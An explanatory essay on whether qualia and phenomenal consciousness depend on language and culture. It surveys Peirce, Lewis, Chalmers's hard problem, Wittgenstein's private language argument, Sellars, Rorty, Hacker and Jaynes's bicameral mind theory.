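# Does the concept of qualia depend on language and culture, and what would that mean for the hard problem of consciousness?

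## What qualia and the hard problem are

Qualia (singular quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, the taste of coffee, and the hurt of a toothache. Philosophers of mind use the word mostly to ask how such feelings fit into the world that physics and biology describe. The sharpest version of that question, called the hard problem of consciousness, is why the workings of a brain come with any feeling at all. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that how people describe qualia, and perhaps qualia themselves, depend on the language and history of a community. Others think a toothache feels the way it does regardless of what anyone says about it. Comparing these views requires first separating the different meanings the word has had and the several problems it is used to discuss.

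### Where the word came from

*Quale* is Latin for "of what kind". The word entered English in the nineteenth century, as Brian Keeley notes in a history of the concept, and Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, made it a technical term. In *On a New List of Categories* (1868), Peirce asked what the word "black" contributes to the sentence "This stove is black". He answered that we first think of blackness by itself, as a pure abstraction, and then apply it to the stove as a hypothesis. He called such an abstraction a "ground" and defined a quale as "that which refers to a ground". On this definition, the quale is the stove considered as something black, not an inner feeling. Peirce also warned that introspection is untrustworthy when it suggests that a quality is given in the impression.

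Elsewhere Peirce used "quale" in a sense closer to the present one, for what a moment of consciousness is like as a whole. In this sense, purple has its own quale, although it is a mixture of red and blue, and so does each work of art, each day and each week. Kłóś (2015), in *Qualia z punktu widzenia Peirce’owskich kategorii*, stresses that such a quale has no parts. Someone sitting by a fire may later list the light, the warmth and the sound of a voice, but the list comes from reflection, and the feeling at the time was undivided.

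*The origins of qualia* (Crane, 2000) shows that the modern technical sense comes from *Mind and the World Order* (1929), a book about knowledge by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Lewis thought that experience has two elements, something given to the mind and the mind's interpretation of it, and that the given stays the same no matter what anyone thinks or wants. Qualia were the recognisable qualities of the given. They can recur, as the same immediate redness recurs on different occasions, but they are not properties of things, because a vase that is blue all day produces many different colour qualia as the light changes. Qualia also have no names, and a speaker can at most say what something "looks like" or when the quale occurs. Lewis wrote that if one quale in a person's experience could be replaced by another, nothing in that person's dealings with other people would change. So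 qualia in the modern sense were indescribable from the start, since to describe the given is to begin interpreting it.

Lewis's "given" was closely related to the *sense-datum* of British philosophers such as G. E. Moore and H. H. Price, meaning whatever a perceiver is directly aware of. When Price looked at a tomato, he could doubt that it was a tomato, because it might be painted wax, but he could not doubt that something red and round, the sense-datum, was present to his consciousness. On Crane's reading, a quale is a property of a sense-datum, and so a property of what one experiences.

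Neither Lewis nor Nelson Goodman, whose *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) did much to spread the term, thought that qualia had any bearing on how mind relates to body. Crane traces that connection to a 1958 essay by Herbert Feigl. As the century went on, philosophers gave up sense-data, which had come to look like mysterious non-physical objects, but they kept qualia and treated them as properties of the experience itself rather than of sense-data.

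Qualia in this sense entered the argument over physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Thomas Nagel asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. A zoologist could learn everything about the bat's brain and its echolocation and still not know how things seem to the bat, because an objective description moves away from any particular point of view, and how things seem to the bat is a fact about the bat's point of view. Frank Jackson imagined in 1982 a scientist called Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When Mary walks out and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, so there seems to be more to know than the physical facts.

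Physicalists have answered Jackson in two main ways. David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis) and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red but learns no new fact. Others hold that she grasps a fact she already knew through a new concept, much as a reader might discover that Cicero is Tully. The second answer needs a theory of the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences, and Michael Tye's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, revised in 2025, reports no agreement on what that theory should look like.

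Champagne (2016), in *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, quotes a claim that philosophers introduced the word "qualia" precisely to capture what escapes natural science. That fits Jackson's use well enough, but it doesn't fit Peirce's stove example well, and Lewis used the word for a different purpose.

### A loose sense and a strict one

In the loose sense, qualia are how experiences feel to the person who has them. Tye thinks it difficult to deny that there are qualia of this sort. The strict sense adds a theory of what such feelings are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) lists four properties that tradition ascribes to qualia, which can be illustrated with a toothache. Qualia are ineffable, so even an eloquent patient cannot convey to the dentist exactly how the tooth feels. They are intrinsic, meaning that the ache's quality does not depend on what causes the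 ache or what it makes the patient do, just as an object's mass, unlike its weight, does not depend on gravity. They are private, so no test of the patient's nerves or behaviour could settle whether this ache feels like the dentist's own aches. And the patient knows them directly, just by having them.

Dennett granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, but he denied that any of them is special in these ways. He suspected that using "qualia" in the loose sense leads back to the strict one.

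There are intermediate uses too. The one that Tye finds most common in recent years treats qualia as intrinsic features that give an experience its feel without representing anything in the world. People can sound flatly opposed when they only mean different things. Crane noticed that Ned Block thought the existence of qualia too obvious to need a definition, while Gilbert Harman and Tye thought it obvious that visual experience has none. Yet the same Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes it for granted that there are qualia, meaning the loose sense. (Linguistic anthropologists have a use of their own, which started from Peirce, according to the International Encyclopedia of Linguistic Anthropology's *Qualia* (2021). The hard problem does not turn on it.)

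### The gap, the hard problem and the meta-problem

Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. *Access consciousness* is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. When a tooth aches, the pain is phenomenal, while the patient's ability to name the tooth, chew on the other side and decide to ring the dentist is access.

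Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness normally occur together. To show how they could occur separately, Block described someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. Block thinks this person experienced the noise all along, but that it became available for thought only at noon. Someone who disagrees can say that the person did not consciously hear the drill until noon. In *Explaining the Qualitative Dimension of Consciousness*, Champagne calls Block's claim that phenomenal consciousness exists in its own right controversial. He attributes its apparent separateness to a human ability to consider one aspect of a thing apart from the rest, as Peirce considered blackness apart from the stove.

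Joseph Levine's *explanatory gap*, a phrase from 1983, concerns phenomenal consciousness. Levine held that a good explanation lets one deduce the thing it explains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses lightning as the example. Lightning is an electrical discharge, so anyone who knows that the conditions for a large discharge held over a field at ten o'clock can deduce that there was lightning there at that time. Now suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre and the standard example in this literature. The firing of the fibres does not seem to explain why the state hurts, or why it feels like this and not like an itch, and further detail about the fibres does not seem to help. Pain may still be a physical process despite this gap in explanation.

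David Chalmers named the *hard problem* in 1995 to contrast it with the "easy" problems. An easy problem is to explain how the brain performs some function, such as how a signal from a tooth reaches the systems that control speech, so that a patient can say where it hurts. Such a problem may take a century to solve, but it is easy in the sense that we know an answer would describe a mechanism that performs the function.

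Biologists explained the gene by first defining it through its function, as the unit of hereditary transmission. They then found that regions of DNA play that role and concluded that genes are regions of DNA. Chalmers argued that experience cannot be explained this way because it cannot be defined by its function. In his view, even a full account of every function connected with a toothache, including detection, avoidance and complaint, would leave a question unanswered: "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?"

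Chalmers supports this with the philosophical *zombie*, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie with a decayed tooth would wince, complain and book an appointment without feeling any pain. The argument does not require zombies to exist. If being in pain were just performing a function, zombies should be inconceivable, but people seem able to conceive of them. Replies in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include that people who think they are imagining a zombie may be imagining a creature that is only very similar to a human being, and that what people can conceive is a poor guide to what is possible.

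Many writers do not distinguish the explanatory gap from the hard problem, but the two differ in emphasis. The gap is about why a brain state feels the way it does, while the hard problem is about why there is any feeling.

Chalmers later named a further problem, the *meta-problem*, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. A patient might say, "You could scan my head all day and still not know what this is like." Nerves and muscles produce that remark, so explaining why the patient makes it is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense, and the patient's zombie duplicate would make it too. Chalmers calls the judgements behind such remarks *problem intuitions*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the features of experience that prompt them under three names: immediacy, the impression that nothing stands between people and their own conscious states; indescribability;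 and independence, the ease with which people imagine the same mental processes occurring with different qualities or with none. These features all concern how experience seems to people. It might seem that way because of the nature of experience, the way a brain keeps track of its own states, or the way people learn to talk about their sensations.

### Four things that might depend on language

Whether qualia depend on language and culture is, for this reason, several questions in one. A toothache involves at least four things that might:

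1. *The word "quale" and its definition.* Most people with a toothache have never met the word. Philosophers have it from a line of writers that includes Peirce, Lewis and Dennett, and its meaning shifted along the way.
2. *The belief that the ache has a private, inexplicable quality.* This is a belief about the ache and a different thing from the ache. A toddler with a bad tooth presumably lacks it.
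3. *The particular character of the ache.* It throbs or stabs, and one person finds it bearable where another does not. Perhaps it would feel different to someone who grew up with other words for pain and other customs about it.
4. *The fact that it hurts at all.* A creature with the same inflamed nerve but no language and no community might feel what the patient feels, or might feel nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes that the word "qualia" and its definition depend on language and culture, as every technical term does. This alone settles little, because the word "electron" also has a history, and physicists do not conclude that electrons began with it. People disagree about whether a toothache is similarly independent of language and culture, including beliefs about the ache, its character and the hurting itself.

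A philosopher can give different answers about whether language and culture shape the belief in qualia, the character of an experience such as an ache, and whether the ache is felt at all. The belief could be a local product of European philosophy even if an ache would hurt the same anywhere. Words could also affect the character of an ache without being needed for it to hurt. But if the hurting depends on language, the ache's character must too, because an ache that nobody feels has no character.

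The answers also bear on different problems. Where the belief comes from is part of the meta-problem, why the ache feels the way it does falls under the explanatory gap, and why it hurts at all is the hard problem. A survey that found people without the belief would therefore not be direct evidence about how their teeth feel, and a finding that speakers of two languages feel pain differently would not explain why either group feels pain at all.

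## How words for sensations are learned: Wittgenstein, Sellars and Rorty

From the 1950s on, several philosophers argued that nobody could have even the concept of an inner feeling without a language that other people could share. They were rejecting the common view that a child feels a toothache, notices what it is like, and only then learns the word "toothache" as a label for it. C. I. Lewis's account of the given fits that view, and so does a patient's insistence that nobody else can know what this ache is like.

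### The diary and the beetle

The best-known argument, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), begins with a suggestion about how a child might learn the word "pain". The child gets hurt and cries, and adults teach it exclamations and later whole sentences to use instead of crying. On this view, "I have a toothache" is a more articulate way of crying, not a report on something the child has observed within. Everyone can hear the cry, so adults can tell whether the child is using the new words properly.

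Wittgenstein then asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A secret code, such as the one Samuel Pepys used for his diary, would not count. Law (2025) points out in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* that other people could work out Pepys's meanings and eventually did. The speaker of a private language could not teach its words to anyone, even in principle. If qualia in the strict sense exist, a name for one would be a word of this kind.

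Wittgenstein imagines people who show no outward signs of pain. Nobody could teach a child among them the word "toothache", but perhaps a very clever child could invent a name for the feeling. He asks what the child would have done in inventing it. Someone who points at a vase and says a new word may be naming the vase, its colour, its shape or its material, and a hearer has to know already which of these the word is for. Naming a pain takes similar preparation. English speakers can introduce a new word such as "twinge" because they already know how to use the word "pain", but the clever child has no such word.

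For the sake of argument Wittgenstein lets this difficulty pass and imagines someone keeping a diary. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The diarist has a certain sensation, writes "S" in a calendar, and intends to write "S" whenever the sensation comes back.
2. The diarist cannot define "S" in words, because other people could understand such a definition.
3. So the diarist defines "S" by a kind of inward pointing, concentrating on the sensation while writing the sign.
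4. This achieves something only if it sets up a connection between sign and sensation that the diarist can later get right or wrong.
5. A week later the diarist writes "S" again. Nothing makes this use correct except the diarist's impression that it is.
6. But if "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", then there is no such thing as being right, and "S" means nothing, even to the diarist.

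According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein's doubt in the fifth step is whether the diarist gave "S" a meaning in the first place. Many readers have instead taken the step to be about the diarist forgetting what S felt like, and on that reading the argument would rule out ordinary language too, since people can also forget what public words mean. If "S" in the second entry means "the sort of thing I am feeling now", the diarist cannot write it falsely, so the entry states nothing. If it means "the sort of thing I felt last week", the diarist must have picked out a sort last week, and feeling that they remember doing so cannot make it true. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

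An opponent can answer that the sensation itself sets the standard, so "S" is correct if today's ache is the same as last week's, whether or not anyone can check. I find this reply hard to dismiss, but the point about the vase counts against it. Two aches may both throb while one is sharper and further back in the jaw. Whether they are "the same" depends on which likenesses count, and the first ache alone does not settle that. The argument leaves open whether something other than language, such as a settled habit of noticing throbs, could do so.

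The opponent may fall back on saying that the diarist at least *has something*. Wittgenstein replies that "sensation", "has" and "something" are all words of the common language, so the diarist is not yet entitled to use them. He says that philosophers who keep retreating like this end up wanting to make an inarticulate sound.

The diarist can still give "S" a use. Suppose a manometer shows that the diarist's blood pressure has risen whenever the diarist writes "S". The diarist can then tell without the instrument when the pressure is up, and "S" has a public meaning. It no longer matters whether the diarist recognises the sensation correctly, because the predictions would be just as accurate if the diarist misidentified it every time.

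Wittgenstein makes the same point about everybody at once with his example of the beetle in the box. Each person has a box, and everyone calls what is in their own box a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" has a use among these people, that use cannot be to name the thing in the box. C. I. Lewis had noticed that swapping one quale for another would change nothing in a person's dealings with others, but he still accepted qualia as something words cannot convey. Wittgenstein concluded instead that words for sensations do not work by naming such things.

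Wittgenstein accepts that people have sensations. In the beetle remark he claims only that if "pain" worked as the name of a private object, the object would be irrelevant to the word's use. When his opponent complains that he makes the sensation into a nothing, he answers that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He also asks what difference could be greater than that between pain-behaviour with and without pain. The child in his example cries before it can speak. He rejects the belief that an ache has a quality which only the sufferer can identify and name.

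The phrase "not a something" still sounds strange, since a pain is there when one feels it. Mühlhölzer (2020), in *Nicht einmal ein Etwas*, concedes that the pain is there, but only for the moment. Someone in the diarist's situation has no objective standard for judging whether it is the same pain as an earlier one, though a speaker of a public language is better placed to judge.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a language needs an actual community. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that, on Wittgenstein's view, someone means addition by "plus" only if a community accepts that person as having passed its tests for using the word. Others think, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that Wittgenstein's argument requires only that other people *could* learn the language. A Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island from birth, might then devise signs for the things around him, because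 those things do not depend on his impressions of them. On Kripke's reading, the concept of pain depends on an actual community, and so perhaps on which community it is, whereas on the other reading it needs only a public expression of pain, such as crying or flinching, which may be much the same everywhere.

### The necktie shop

Wittgenstein's diarist fails to name a sensation. A defender of the given might say that people *know* what they are sensing all the same, before they name anything. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), called this idea the Myth of the Given. He argued that believers in sense-data were trying to hold on to three claims:

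- To sense something red is already to know, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn before they can know that something is of a certain kind.

Any two of these rule out the third. If sensing is knowing and needs no learning, for instance, then some knowledge of kinds needs no learning either. Sellars thought the theorists had confused having sensations, which babies and animals do without training, with knowing that something is red, which can serve as evidence for other beliefs. He rejected the claim that sensing is knowing. On his view, a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without it seeming to the baby that something red and triangular is there.

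Sellars used a story about a necktie shop to answer one defence of the given. According to this defence, I may be wrong that a necktie is green, but I can't be wrong that it *looks* green to me, and nobody had to teach me that. In the story, John works in the shop and has learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever seen things in normal light. After the shop gets electric lighting, he offers a customer, Jim, a tie that he calls green. Jim takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue, and reminds him that ties don't change colour just by being moved.

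John is at a loss. The next time someone asks about the tie indoors, he suppresses the impulse to say "It is green" and says "It is blue". He infers that it is blue rather than seeing that it is, and he has no other way to report what is in front of him. Later he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

According to Sellars, John's friends have taught him to hold back a claim, rather than to notice a new fact that is more private and safer to report than the colour of the tie. Someone who says they see that a tie is green describes their experience as containing the claim "this is green" and endorses that claim. Someone who says the tie looks green mentions the same claim without endorsing it. Nobody could learn to hold back a claim before learning to make it, so "looks green" depends on "is green". The account also explains how a tie can look red without looking any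 particular shade of red, just as someone can believe that an obelisk is tall without believing that it is any particular number of feet tall. This would be puzzling if the look were an object with its own definite colour.

For C. I. Lewis, a speaker could at most express qualia by saying how something looks. If Sellars is right, people learn to speak this way only after they can talk about the colors of objects such as neckties and tomatoes, and it seems safe from error because the speaker claims less.

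Sellars went further and held that having the concept of green takes more than responding to green things with the word "green". John also has to know what kind of light is right for judging colours, which requires many other concepts. This looks circular, because he seems to need the concepts to acquire them. Sellars replied that a child slowly picks up separate habits of response, which amount to a concept only once enough of them are in place.

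Sellars's general thesis, psychological nominalism, is that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". This includes awareness of what sort of experience one is having. He still believed in sensations, and allowed that they help cause the link between the word "red" and red things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* compares his treatment of them to the way physicists posit tiny particles. In his account, people introduce the concept of a sensation to explain what others do and say, and then learn to apply it to themselves directly, without inference.

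### Infants and animals

The thesis seems open to the objection that creatures without language tell things apart all the time. Kuzeev (2020), in *Language and Consciousness*, gives the example of infants, who distinguish colours and shapes long before they have concepts of roundness or blueness. He also quotes a 2005 claim by José Musacchio that higher animals have phenomenal concepts (concepts of how their experiences feel) and that such concepts preceded language by many millennia.

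A Sellarsian answers that a creature can tell things apart without being aware of anything *as* a kind of thing. A parrot could learn to squawk "green" at green ties and stay silent at blue ones. Under the new lamps it would squawk "green" at John's blue tie, just as John called it green, but nobody could show the parrot that it had made a mistake. It could not withdraw the claim, give a reason, or say that the tie only looks green. On this view, an infant who stares longer at a new colour than at a familiar one is in much the same position.

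This answer defends the thesis by making it less surprising than it first sounds. The infant still has different sensations and responds to the differences, but it can't make or correct judgements about them. An animal would be a harder case than the parrot if it learned a category, extended it to new examples and changed its behaviour after a mistake. Experiments with infants and with people who lack language can show how much of this happens without words, but whether to call it "awareness of a kind" depends partly on how demanding we decide that phrase should be.

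Wittgenstein's and Sellars's arguments are about what a person needs in order to think of a pain as a certain kind of thing, and above all as an inner quality that only the sufferer knows. They give no reason to doubt that a teething baby feels pain.

### People who report their nerves

If people learn to think about their sensations from those around them, people elsewhere might learn to think about them quite differently. Richard Rorty, an American philosopher strongly influenced by Sellars, imagined such a case in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). His Antipodeans live on a distant planet and build houses and write poems much as people on Earth do. Neurology was the first science in which they made great advances, and they talk about their nerves where others would talk about feelings. When a child heads for a hot stove, its mother shouts that it will stimulate its C-fibres.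 The Antipodeans speak of what they want and believe, but have no notion of a mind and no words for how things feel.

Philosophers from Earth want to know whether the Antipodeans have sensations, so they connect an Antipodean's brain to an Earthling's, allowing the speech centre of either to receive signals from the other's C-fibres. This does not settle the question, because the talk is about C-fibres whenever the Antipodean's speech centre is in control and about pain whenever the Earthling's is. When asked what the firing feels like, the Antipodean does not quite understand the question but agrees that stimulated C-fibres are terrible things to have.

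Rorty concluded that no discovery could settle whether the Antipodeans have feels that they never mention, and that philosophers should drop the question. He applied this to physicalists as well. Some physicalists said that pain *is* the firing of nerves, and others said that there is no pain, only the firing. In a passage that *After Metaphysics*, an essay on eliminativism, takes as its epigraph, Rorty called both views "awkward attempts" to express a natural reaction to meeting the Antipodeans. (In 1993 he restated the quarrel as one about whether anything has intrinsic properties, apart from its relations to other things.)

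The weak point in the story is the remark about terrible things to have. An Antipodean toddler presumably learns "my C-fibres are firing" the way Wittgenstein's child learns "it hurts", as a replacement for crying. If so, the phrase may simply be the Antipodean way of saying "it hurts", and the story would show only that a language can do without the philosophers' word "quale".

Wittgenstein considered a similar case in a manuscript remark that the same essay quotes. He supposed that people could see one another's nervous systems at work and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. He believed that they would not have our concept of pain, "although maybe a related one", because their life would look quite different. That seems to me the more careful conclusion. If onlookers could correct a sufferer by inspecting the nerves, the sufferer would no longer have the last say on whether "pain" was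 the right word, and the impression that pain is private might never arise. But the lack of that impression would not show that the pain itself had changed. A defender of qualia will add that a question can have an answer even if no experiment could find it, just as the diarist's opponent held that "S" could be correct although nobody could check.

### "What it is like"

The Antipodean is puzzled by a question about how something feels, and Peter Hacker, a British philosopher and a leading commentator on Wittgenstein, thinks English speakers should be too. *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* (Hacker, 2002) examines the phrase "there is something it is like", which entered this debate through Nagel's essay on the bat. Hacker notes that Nagel never says what it is like for anyone to have any particular experience.

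Hacker looks at when people actually ask how an experience feels. Someone who has regained their sight can be asked how it feels to see again, and an answer such as "wonderful" or "strange" expresses their attitude to seeing. An ordinary person asked how it feels to see a table will wonder what the questioner wants to know. Seeing a lamp post and seeing a postbox are different experiences, but they differ in what the person sees, and neither has to feel like anything. Pain is an exception, because pains are disagreeable by definition.

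Even where an experience does have a feel in this sense, the feel does not tell it apart from others. Smelling roses and smelling lilac are different experiences, yet someone may find both simply delightful. The difference lies in the smells, which Hacker counts as what a person experiences and not as qualities of the experiencing. He concludes that qualia are "figments of the philosophical imagination". (The word "consciousness" is a latecomer as well. According to Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, the ancients had no such term, and the Latin *conscio* meant sharing knowledge with someone, or else simply knowing well.)

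Hacker is persuasive about ordinary English, where "what was it like?" usually does ask for an opinion. But someone who uses the phrase as Nagel did can say that they never meant an attitude. A colour-blind person and a person with normal sight may look at the same postbox with the same indifference, and most people would still say that their experiences differ. Hacker can describe this as a difference in which colours each of them can tell apart. A toothache is harder to treat in this way, because a throbbing ache and a stabbing one may be equally dreadful, and the difference does not lie in something outside the sufferer, such as a smell or a postbox. It is natural to say that the aches feel different, and qualia in the loose sense are no more than that. Hacker's argument is mostly effective against the stricter idea that every experience, even seeing a lamp post, has its own special feel.

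### Concepts that contain the experience

David Chalmers thinks that people can form concepts of their experiences from the experiences themselves. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, works out how. Suppose that I look at a red apple. My experience has a quality, which he calls phenomenal redness to distinguish it from the redness of the apple, and I can think of that quality in at least four ways:

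- as the quality that red things typically cause in normal people in my community, which is roughly what the public phrase "red experience" expresses;
- as the quality that red things typically cause in me;
- as *this* quality, whatever it happens to be, which I pick out by attending to it;
- as the quality it is, by its own nature.

Chalmers calls a concept of the last kind a *pure phenomenal concept*. When it forms, the experience is part of the concept, because the quality I am attending to helps to make up the content of my thought. Quotation works similarly, since the phrase "the word 'cat'" refers to a word by containing it, and Papineau has developed an account of phenomenal concepts along these lines. Papineau is a physicalist, so the idea that a concept contains an experience does not by itself favour either side of the debate over physicalism.

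The case of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, shows why Chalmers separates these concepts. She can have the community's concept before she sees red, since she knows that tomatoes cause a certain kind of experience in normal people. When she sees a tomato, she forms a pure concept of the quality and learns that the experience people call "red" is like *this*. As far as she knew before, it might have been like something else. So the two concepts must differ, even though they pick out the same quality.

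This scheme is compatible with much of what Wittgenstein and Sellars wanted to establish. Chalmers does not deny that "red experience" is a public expression whose meaning depends on red things and other people. Yousofipour (2026) makes the division explicit using Tyler Burge's view that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on how the community uses them. According to Yousofipour, this dependence applies to concepts that pick out an experience by its relations, and to the standing concepts that a person keeps after the experience is over. It does not apply to pure phenomenal concepts, because the experience itself constitutes them.

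The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "concept". For Sellars, having a concept means being able to make claims that can be wrong, and knowing enough else to take them back. For Chalmers, a concept is a component of thought, and an experience can be part of a concept. A person could therefore have a pure phenomenal concept in Chalmers's sense without having any concept in Sellars's sense. Wittgenstein and Sellars accept that there are sensations, and Chalmers accepts that "toothache" is a public word, so neither side denies what the other most wants to defend.

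Chalmers and Wittgenstein do disagree about what attention can achieve. Chalmers holds that when someone attends to an experience and judges that it has *this* quality, using a concept partly made up of that experience, the judgement cannot be false. He considers this a special but limited kind of knowledge. Wittgenstein thinks a judgement that could not be wrong is not a judgement at all, which was his objection to the diary entry that meant "the sort of thing I am feeling now". Mary's case gives Chalmers a good reply, because her discovery seems to be more than an empty remark.

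But Mary leaves her room with a full scientific vocabulary, including the idea of an experience and of how colours differ, so she knows what kind of thing she is attending to. Wittgenstein's clever child does not know what kind of thing it is attending to, so when it attends to its aching tooth, nothing has yet settled whether "this" means the throb, its place or its badness. A follower of Chalmers can say that attention selects one of these without words. A follower of Wittgenstein will say that selecting the throb rather than the place already involves sorting the experience, which the child has not yet learned to do.

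## The view that culture creates experience

Wittgenstein and Sellars argued that people learn from others how to think about their sensations, but neither doubted that a teething baby feels pain. Constructivists about experience treat even that as an open question, because they think culture produces phenomenal consciousness itself, not only the way people talk about it. Few philosophers accept this, and most find the best-known theory behind it, about the ancient Greeks, absurd.

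### Jaynes on the ancient mind

The American psychologist Julian Jaynes spent years looking for the origin of consciousness in how animals learn, but gave this up once he became convinced that learning does not require consciousness. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he proposed that people became conscious long after they began to speak, in some places little more than three thousand years ago. He restated the theory in a lecture, *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind* (1986), where he called consciousness "a linguistic skill learned in human history".

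The claim is less extreme than it sounds, because Jaynes counts very little as consciousness. In 1901 Karl Marbe, a graduate student at Würzburg, asked his professors, who were practised at introspection, to judge which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. They were conscious of the task and the weights, but not of making the judgment. Jaynes concluded that people can think without being conscious of it. He also excluded perception, arguing that if it required consciousness, white blood cells would be conscious, since they sense bacteria and devour them. He thought people overlook how much they do unconsciously because they can only notice what they are conscious of, just as someone searching a dark room with a flashlight sees light wherever they point it.

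Jaynes explained the rest of our inner life, including planning, reminiscing and deliberating, by metaphor. Someone long ago might have solved a problem and exclaimed the equivalent of "I see it!" People see things in a space, from one side or another, and the word "see" brings these associations with it. After enough repetition, people seem to have an inner space where they can approach a problem, look at it from a new viewpoint or leave it at the back of the mind. Jaynes called this space *mind-space* and the one who sees in it the *analog I*, a counterpart of the person who looks around in ordinary space. Many people remember their last swim by picturing themselves from above, though they never saw themselves that way at the time. Jaynes attributed this view to the analog I.

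If people built mind-space out of words, it cannot be older than words, so Jaynes looked for a period when people could talk but had no mind-space. He thought he found one in the oldest parts of the *Iliad*, where nobody introspects or deliberates. When a hero faces a serious choice, a god tells him what to do and he does it. Jaynes took these gods to be hallucinated voices. He called this mentality *bicameral*, after a legislature with two chambers, because one part of the mind gave orders and the other obeyed, and neither was conscious. He thought it broke down in Mesopotamia around 1400 BC, as populations grew and migrated and as writing spread, because people can turn away from a written command but not from a voice in the head. In texts from that period, people complain that the gods have left. By about 600 BC the Athenian Solon was talking about the mind much as people do now.

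Jaynes admitted that the *Iliad* contains many exceptions to his theory, such as a long speech by Nestor, and pointed out that later poets had added to the poem, so it is hard to say which passage would have counted against him. In *Greek Zombies*, Sleutels (2006) defends Jaynes against the charge of absurdity but concedes that silence in a text is poor evidence that its authors lacked a concept, because records perish and people leave things unsaid. Sleutels thinks Jaynes has better evidence where the texts offer a rival picture of the mind. Agamemnon, for instance, says that Zeus and fate, rather than he himself, caused him to take Achilles' mistress. But Agamemnon may well have thought the matter over before he took her, even though he blamed Zeus afterwards.

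Even if Jaynes was right about the Greeks, his theory would not show that they felt no pain. He excluded perception from his account of consciousness, and Sleutels judges that what Jaynes called consciousness is much closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. On this reading, a bicameral warrior could have had a toothache without any inner space in which to reflect on it. Sleutels leaves that possibility open, but doubts that anyone could ever establish that such a warrior felt anything.

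### Things that depend on their concepts

Ned Block reviewed Jaynes's book in 1981 and accused him of confusing consciousness with the concept of consciousness. Block argued that even if Jaynes had his history right, he would have shown only that people acquired the concept late. People were conscious long before that, Block said, just as there was gravity before Newton.

The objection assumes that consciousness, like gravity, existed before people had a concept of it. Dennett questions this assumption in *Julian Jaynes’s Software Archeology* (1986), where he compares Jaynes with Thomas Hobbes, who traced morality to a compact that people made to escape the state of nature. Nobody, including Hobbes, thought this was accurate history. But it would be a mistake to object that right and wrong already existed and people merely lacked the concepts. Lions that kill wildebeest are not doing wrong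 without noticing it. Right and wrong exist only among creatures that have certain concepts, including the concepts of right and wrong.

Money and baseball are similar. Sleutels imagines people who happen to go through the motions of a baseball game. He thinks they are not playing baseball until one of them says "Let's do that again" and can explain what "that" is.

Dennett read Jaynes as making the same argument about consciousness. "You can't have consciousness until you have the concept of consciousness," he wrote, and admitted that it sounded paradoxical. In *Get Real* (1994), a reply to his critics, he took the slogan back, calling it a deliberate overstatement. His considered view was that consciousness depends on a family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness. On this view, a child would need to have learned something to have a toothache, but would not need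 a theory of the mind.

Constructivists face the objection that a creature must already be conscious to have concepts, so concepts could not be what makes it conscious. Dennett replied that there are unconscious concepts. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles gives it some concept of an obstacle, and nobody supposes that this makes the robot conscious. Sleutels develops the reply by distinguishing two kinds of concept. Modern people can use their concept of a cow in reasoning, for instance to infer that cows give milk. A bicameral person would have had only a settled way of responding to cows and to similar things, such as pictures of cows. Sellars would not have called this a concept, but the constructivist needs only some abilities that people can acquire from one another before they are conscious.

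The comparison with morality shows that some things depend on concepts, but not that experience does. Dennett's own account of the state of nature suggests that it doesn't. Among wild animals, he says, "There is killing, there is pain," but no "ought". In this account, the wildebeest's pain, like gravity, exists before any concepts do. Dennett could answer that he was only setting the scene for Hobbes, and he later questioned how much animals are conscious of. Still, the example works because readers can easily imagine a world with pain and no morality. It is much harder to imagine people getting their teeth knocked out and feeling nothing until they have the right concepts.

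### How culture might reorganise a brain

Dennett came to describe the cultural ingredient in terms of *memes*, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that people copy from one another, such as the wheel, the calendar or the alphabet. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he held that human consciousness is "too recent an innovation to be hard-wired into the innate machinery" and that it "is itself a huge complex of memes". Block quotes and attacks these claims, which he counts among the book's main ones, in *What Is Dennett’s Theory a Theory of?*. He takes them to mean that consciousness is like software that culture installs on hardware supplied by biological evolution. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett compares a person cut off from memes, by deafness or isolation, to a hermit crab in a world without empty shells.

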